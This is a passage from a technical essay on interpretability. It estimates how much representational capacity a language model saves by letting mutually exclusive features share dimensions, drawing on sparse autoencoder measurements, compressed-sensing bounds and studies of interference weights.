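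In the same experiments, most latents responded to only one concept, but it took at least ten latents to capture a concept well. Counting only one latent per sibling could therefore miss most coincidences. Suppose two siblings have ten latents each, and each latent fires on a different tenth of its sibling's occurrences. If the siblings coincide on one in twenty of their occurrences, a latent from one will coincide with a given latent from the other on only about one in two hundred of its firings. The ratio of observed to chance co-occurrence stays the same, because each latent is also rarer than its sibling.

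### Correlation and independence

Even an accurate count shows only whether two latents fire together. Mueller and colleagues tested whether latents that looked separate by such measures also had separate effects. They raised one latent to five times its maximum activation and used probes in the last layer to see which concepts changed.

The intended concept usually changed as expected, but other concepts changed too. The average selectivity score, which divides the intended effect by the total effect on the other three concepts, was mostly about 0.3. The side effects together were roughly three times as large as the intended effect. Reducing the correlation between two concepts in the SAE's training data to almost nothing did not solve this problem. Low co-occurrence or low correlation is therefore poor evidence that changing one latent will not affect another concept.

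The effect of raising two latents at once was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so there was little sign of extra harm from the combination. But these tests paired latents for different concepts, such as sentiment and subject area. They did not cover two values of the same concept, which are the most likely to share a direction.

### Coincidences that leave no trace

When features share a direction, interference can hide their co-occurrence. If an antipodal pair cancels, an SAE or probe has nothing to detect. If A and C co-occur in the hexagon, a count would record B once and A and C not at all. Two features will therefore seem more exclusive the more completely they share their dimensions, however often both occur in the text.

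A co-occurrence count of zero can mean that two features never apply together in the text, or that the model cannot represent them together. Activations from a single token and layer cannot distinguish between these explanations. A researcher would have to use the text to identify where both features should apply, then check whether their latents fire as reliably there as in passages where only one applies. Earlier layers may help if the two features are still readable at separate tokens before attention combines them in one vector.

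## How much capacity exclusivity saves once co-occurrence is counted

How much capacity exclusivity saves depends on how later layers read the features, as well as on how often siblings co-occur. With 1,000 features, ten of them active at once, counting the possible combinations suggests that exclusivity saves at most about 15%. But if later layers use a simple readout that compares each feature with a threshold, exclusivity may reduce the dimensions needed by almost 90%. Occasional co-occurrence also affects these two estimates very differently.

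### Counting the allowed combinations

If any ten of the 1,000 features can be active, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible combinations, and specifying one takes 77.8 bits (the base-2 logarithm of that number). If the features instead form ten groups of 100 siblings, with exactly one active member in each, there are 100¹⁰ combinations, and specifying one takes 66.4 bits. Exclusivity therefore saves 11.4 bits, or about 15%.

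Larger groups hardly change the number of bits saved. With K groups of equal size, exclusivity divides the number of combinations by roughly e^K, which saves at most 1.44 bits per active feature. A million features in ten groups would also save about 11.4 bits, but that is only 6% of the 178 bits needed to specify any ten of the million.

To turn combinations into dimensions, Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues (2008), in *Model-Based Compressive Sensing*, use a result by Blumensath and Davies. If the features' directions are random, it is enough for the number of dimensions to be at least

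(2/cδ²) · [ln(2m) + K·ln(12/δ) + t],

where m is the number of allowed combinations and K is the number of active features. The compression may change any allowed input's squared length by at most a fraction δ, c is a constant, and e^(−t) is the largest acceptable chance that the random directions fail.

Exclusivity reduces only the first term in the brackets. The second term accounts for the strengths of the active features, which can vary just as much when siblings exclude each other. The conditions for recovering the features are stricter than this formula suggests. Baraniuk and colleagues guarantee recovery when δ is at most 0.1 for sums of four allowed inputs, and such a sum can contain four siblings from every group. The table leaves out t, and including it would make the percentages slightly smaller.

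| Quantity | Any ten features | One from each group | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits to specify the active features | 77.8 | 66.4 | 15% |
| Expression in brackets, δ = 0.1 | 102 | 95 | 8% |
| The same, for sums of four inputs | 357 | 344 | 4% |

The formula gives a sufficient number of dimensions, not a necessary one, so the true saving could be different. It also assumes a decoder that uses the groups. Baraniuk and colleagues adapt standard algorithms by replacing the step that keeps the K strongest features with one that finds the closest allowed combination. *Discrete Optimization Methods for Group Model Selection in Compressed Sensing* (Bah, Kurtz and Schaudt, 2019) notes that this search is NP-hard for some lists of allowed combinations. The search is easy for separate groups of siblings, because the decoder can keep the strongest member of each group.

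If exactly one of the ten groups has a second active member, that group has 4,950 possible pairs instead of 100 single members. Since it could be any of the ten, there are 495 times as many combinations as when every group has one active member, and specifying one takes about nine more bits. If this happens on only 1% of inputs, the average increase is about 0.17 bits, of which 0.08 is for recording whether an input is an exception and 0.09 is for the nine extra bits on that 1%.

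This average suits file compression, where unusual inputs can have longer codes. A network has the same number of dimensions for every input, so it must either reserve room for the exceptions or get some of them wrong. Reserving room would bring the total to 75.4 bits, compared with 84.3 for any ten or eleven features, so the saving would fall from 15% to 11%.

Getting the exceptions wrong may do little harm if the second sibling is weak. Baraniuk and colleagues show that when an input slightly breaks the assumed structure, the extra error is at most proportional to the size of the part that does not fit. However, the constant in their bound is at least 16, so the bound guarantees very little when the second sibling is fully active.

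### What a threshold readout needs

A single network layer does not search through combinations. A more realistic readout takes the dot product with a feature's direction and checks whether it exceeds a threshold. Suppose that s on/off features are active and that no two directions have a cosine larger than μ in size. Each of the other active features can lower an active feature's reading by μ, so that reading is at least 1 − (s − 1)μ. An inactive feature reads at most sμ. A threshold is certain to separate them if

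μ < 1/(2s − 1).

Duarte and Eldar (2011), in *Structured Compressed Sensing*, use the same inequality to guarantee that a vector uniquely determines its s active features. If only one feature is ever active, the limit is 1, so any set of distinct directions works. If two siblings can be active together, the limit drops to 1/3.

Some layouts break this limit and still work. The three directions at 120° described earlier have cosines of −0.5, but a threshold can still separate two active features from the inactive one. The inequality is the best guarantee available when we know only μ about the directions.

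The number of feature directions that fit in a space falls quickly as μ, the limit on the cosine between any two of them, gets smaller. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that m features can be given random directions with every cosine below μ in about 4·ln(m)/μ² dimensions. Roughly e^(dμ²/4) features therefore fit in d dimensions, and halving μ takes four times as many dimensions for the same number of features.

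In 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 Small's residual stream, this gives about 1.8 billion directions for μ = 1/3 (two active features) but only about 2,200 for μ = 1/5 (three). For μ = 1/7 (four), it gives fewer than the 768 orthogonal directions already available. Exclusivity matters in a network this wide because many features from different groups are active at once. If no token had more than two active features, exclusivity would be unnecessary.

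Suppose each of the ten groups of 100 has its own dimensions, so that only siblings overlap. The cosine between siblings can be anything below 1 if they never co-occur, but must be below 1/3 if two can co-occur. Without groups, when any ten features can be active at once, every cosine must be below 1/19. The Welch bound, which Duarte and Eldar describe, is a lower limit of √[(N − M)/(M(N − 1))] on the largest cosine among N directions in M dimensions. The table lists the minimum numbers of dimensions it implies.

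| Features that can be active together | Dimensions, any gap between readings | Dimensions, gap of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One from each group | 20 | 70 |
| One from each group, plus a second from any one group | At least 90 | At least 270 |
| Any ten | At least 266 | At least 592 |

The figure of 20 comes from putting each group in a plane. Neighbouring directions then have a cosine of 0.998, so even slight noise would cause mistakes. The figure of 70 is more realistic, because seven dimensions can hold 126 directions at least 60° apart, which leaves a gap of 0.5 between active and inactive features.

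With that gap, exclusivity reduces the number of dimensions from at least 592 to 70, or by at least 88%. But allowing just one group to have a second active member raises the number to at least 270, even if that happened on only one input in a million, because a worst-case guarantee has to cover every allowed input.

The two estimates differ mainly because they are based on different decoders. Garg and colleagues compare how many dimensions each decoder needs when k of m features are active. A nonlinear decoder from compressed sensing needs only about k·log(m/k), whereas a linear readout needs nearly k²·log m in the worst case, and adding a bias and an activation function does not help much. The nonlinear decoder already exploits the small number of active features, so exclusivity can't save much more. A threshold readout has to keep the total interference small for every allowed combination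 of features, and exclusivity rules out most of the harmful combinations.

A transformer might fall between these extremes, since later layers can refine what earlier ones read. Vompa (2026) notes in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that transformers can in principle carry out iterative nonlinear decoding, but that nobody knows how much language models use it.

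Large cosines between stored directions also do not always mean large interference. Garg and colleagues distinguish the direction that stores a feature from the direction that a later layer uses to read it. The stored directions for "cat" and "happy" can overlap without any interference if each feature's reading direction is orthogonal to the other's stored direction. But if all the vectors have lengths close to 1 and the readings are accurate, each feature's stored and reading directions must nearly coincide. Longer reading vectors avoid this constraint but can amplify noise, as in the earlier case of almost opposite features.

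### Tolerating occasional errors

The worst case assumes that every overlap pushes a reading the same way. With random directions, some overlaps are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel, and the total from k active features typically grows with √k instead of k. Vompa uses this to show that, without noise, it is enough to have

d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2m/f)

dimensions for every reading to be within ε of its correct value, except with probability f.

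For 50,000 features with ten active, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 1,290 dimensions. The random construction of Garg and colleagues needs about 19,000 dimensions to keep every cosine below 1/19 with the same chance of failure. Their guarantee covers all combinations at once, while Vompa's covers any one combination chosen independently of the directions. A network may therefore need far fewer dimensions if errors on a few combinations are acceptable.

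This also changes how many extra dimensions are needed to allow for an eleventh active feature. The worst-case construction would need 22% more, and Vompa's formula 10% more. If the network instead kept its 1,290 dimensions, the bound on the chance of failure would rise from 1% to about 4.3% on inputs with eleven active features. If 1% of inputs had eleven active features, the average bound across all inputs would rise from 1% to 1.03%.

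Most of this risk comes from false alarms, mainly because inactive features far outnumber active ones. Each inactive feature also receives interference from all k active features, while an active one receives it from only k − 1. Vompa tested a more precise version of the bound on artificial data with up to 4,096 features and 24 active at once, using 40,000 trials per setting. The predicted failure rate came close to the observed rate as failures became rare.

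Rare co-occurrence adds almost no interference if the directions of sibling features are no closer than random ones. But siblings that share a direction because they seldom co-occur don't meet that condition, so the interference from sharing still depends directly on how often they co-occur.

### An estimate from measured rates

A network that lets siblings share dimensions gains whatever it can store in the dimensions it frees, and loses accuracy when the siblings coincide. The net saving is

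V·F − Σ q_ij·D_ij,

where F is the number of dimensions freed and V is the error avoided by using one of them for something else. The sum runs over pairs of siblings that share dimensions, with q_ij the pair's co-occurrence rate over all inputs and D_ij the average damage when both are active. The damage can be negative if the overlap helps, as it did for "December" and "Christmas".

In an example with invented rates, six on/off sibling features are each active on 1% of inputs, and at most two are ever active together. Each freed dimension stores another feature active on 1% of inputs. Without that dimension, the network would always estimate the feature at its average value, making a total squared error of 9.9 per 1,000 inputs.

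The damage figures come from the earlier worked examples, which give 2 for an antipodal pair and an average of 2.4 for pairs in a hexagon. Three antipodal pairs free three of the six dimensions, which avoids an error of 29.7 per 1,000 inputs. If each sibling is active on one in twenty of the inputs where any other is active, both features in a given pair are active on 0.5 of every 1,000 inputs, and the three pairs add an error of 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3. The net error avoided is 26.7. The table gives the other results as error avoided per 1,000 inputs.

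| Layout of the siblings | Compared with | Coincide on 1 in 500 | Coincide on 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three antipodal pairs | One dimension per sibling | 29.6 | 26.7 |
| One hexagon | One dimension per sibling | 38.9 | 21.6 |
| Three antipodal pairs | Each sibling opposite an unrelated feature | 0.5 | −2.4 |

Sharing dimensions is better than giving each sibling its own at both rates, and the higher rate reduces the gain from antipodal pairs by only about a tenth. The hexagon is better than antipodal pairs at the lower rate but worse at the higher rate, because it has 15 pairs of features that can interfere instead of three.

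The last row uses a more demanding baseline, in which the network puts each sibling opposite an unrelated feature, using just as few dimensions. Pairing siblings with each other is then better only if they coincide on fewer than one in a hundred of each other's inputs, the same threshold as before. The benefit of exclusivity is very small against this baseline, since even perfect exclusivity would avoid an error of only 0.6 per 1,000 inputs. This may be the fairer baseline for rare features, because toy networks do superpose sparse, unrelated features.

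The choice of readout can matter as much as the co-occurrence rate. With the cap on readings described earlier, the hexagon's saving at the higher rate would be 27.6, slightly more than the antipodal pairs' 26.7, which the cap doesn't improve. If strengths were spread evenly between 0 and 1 instead of being on or off, coincidences at the higher rate would reduce the antipodal pairs' gain by about 5% instead of 10%.

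Measurement errors matter most when the result is close to zero. Suppose the true co-occurrence rate is one in twenty, but a sparse autoencoder misses nine out of ten co-occurrences. The measured rate would be one in two hundred, and the −2.4 in the last row would become +0.3, which would wrongly favour pairing the siblings.

### Weighting interference by co-activation

Squared error is also only a stand-in for harm to a model's predictions. Research on interference weights comes closer to measuring that harm directly by studying "virtual weights", which give the direct effect of one feature on a later feature or on the score of a possible next token. Garg and colleagues describe a virtual weight between two features as the dot product of the direction written for one and the direction used to read the other. Many of these weights may be the spurious connections mentioned at the start.

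A large virtual weight between two features does nothing if the features are never active together. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that Anthropic therefore scaled virtual weights by co-activation in its circuit-tracing research. Its measure, expected residual attribution (ERA), multiplies the virtual weight from feature B to feature A by the average activation of B, counting B as zero wherever A is inactive. A target-weighted version (TWERA) gives more weight to inputs on which A is strongly active.

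For on/off features, these measures reduce to quantities used above:

ERA = V·q and TWERA = V·q/p_A,

where q is the co-occurrence rate of A and B, and p_A is the share of inputs on which A is active. If V is 0.5, A is active on 1% of inputs and B accompanies it on one in twenty of those, ERA is 0.00025 and TWERA is 0.025. If A and B exclude each other, both measures are zero, however large the virtual weight.

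ERA has the same form as one term of the sum in the previous estimate, with the virtual weight in place of the damage. But it measures influence rather than harm, so a helpful connection and a harmful one can have equal scores. Like a co-occurrence count, it also misses cancellation. If B switches A off whenever both should be active, ERA is zero.

Olah and colleagues compared easily computed measures of this kind in toy networks, where they could calculate how much removing each weight changed the loss. They tested the size of the weight, expected attribution, target-weighted expected attribution and how often the weight had any effect. The results were much more promising when they looked at how much of the total benefit the measures captured than at how many useful weights the measures found.

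One toy network had two sets of 100 features. Each input activated two random features from just one of the sets, so features from different sets were never active together. The weights between sets varied more than the weights within a set, and some of those between sets were very large and negative. Exclusivity should allow this, since a ReLU removes negative interference with an inactive feature.

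Turner and colleagues rewrote a trained one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. They estimated how much each weight changed the model's predictions. They also removed sampled weights one at a time to see whether the loss went up or down.

The largest direct weight from the token "IN" raised the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The weight made predictions worse whenever it affected the output, but the effect was small because other parts of the model usually outweighed it. This is alternating interference, since the weight promotes a token that should be absent. Weighting by co-activation would treat such a connection as unused, although it slightly raises the loss.

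Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on predictions raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, the total harm from harmful weights was about 8% of the total benefit from helpful ones. This ratio roughly indicates how much interference the model tolerates, but the effects of single weights do not simply add up when many are removed. The sample also mixes every kind of connection, so it does not show how much of the harm came from sibling features that co-occurred.

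No study cited so far, including those by Turner and colleagues and Olah and colleagues, estimates how much capacity exclusivity saves in a language model. Researchers could estimate the damage from co-occurrence by measuring effects on loss for known sibling features, comparing passages that call for both with passages that call for only one. They would also need to estimate how much a freed dimension lowers loss, perhaps by comparing models trained at slightly different widths.
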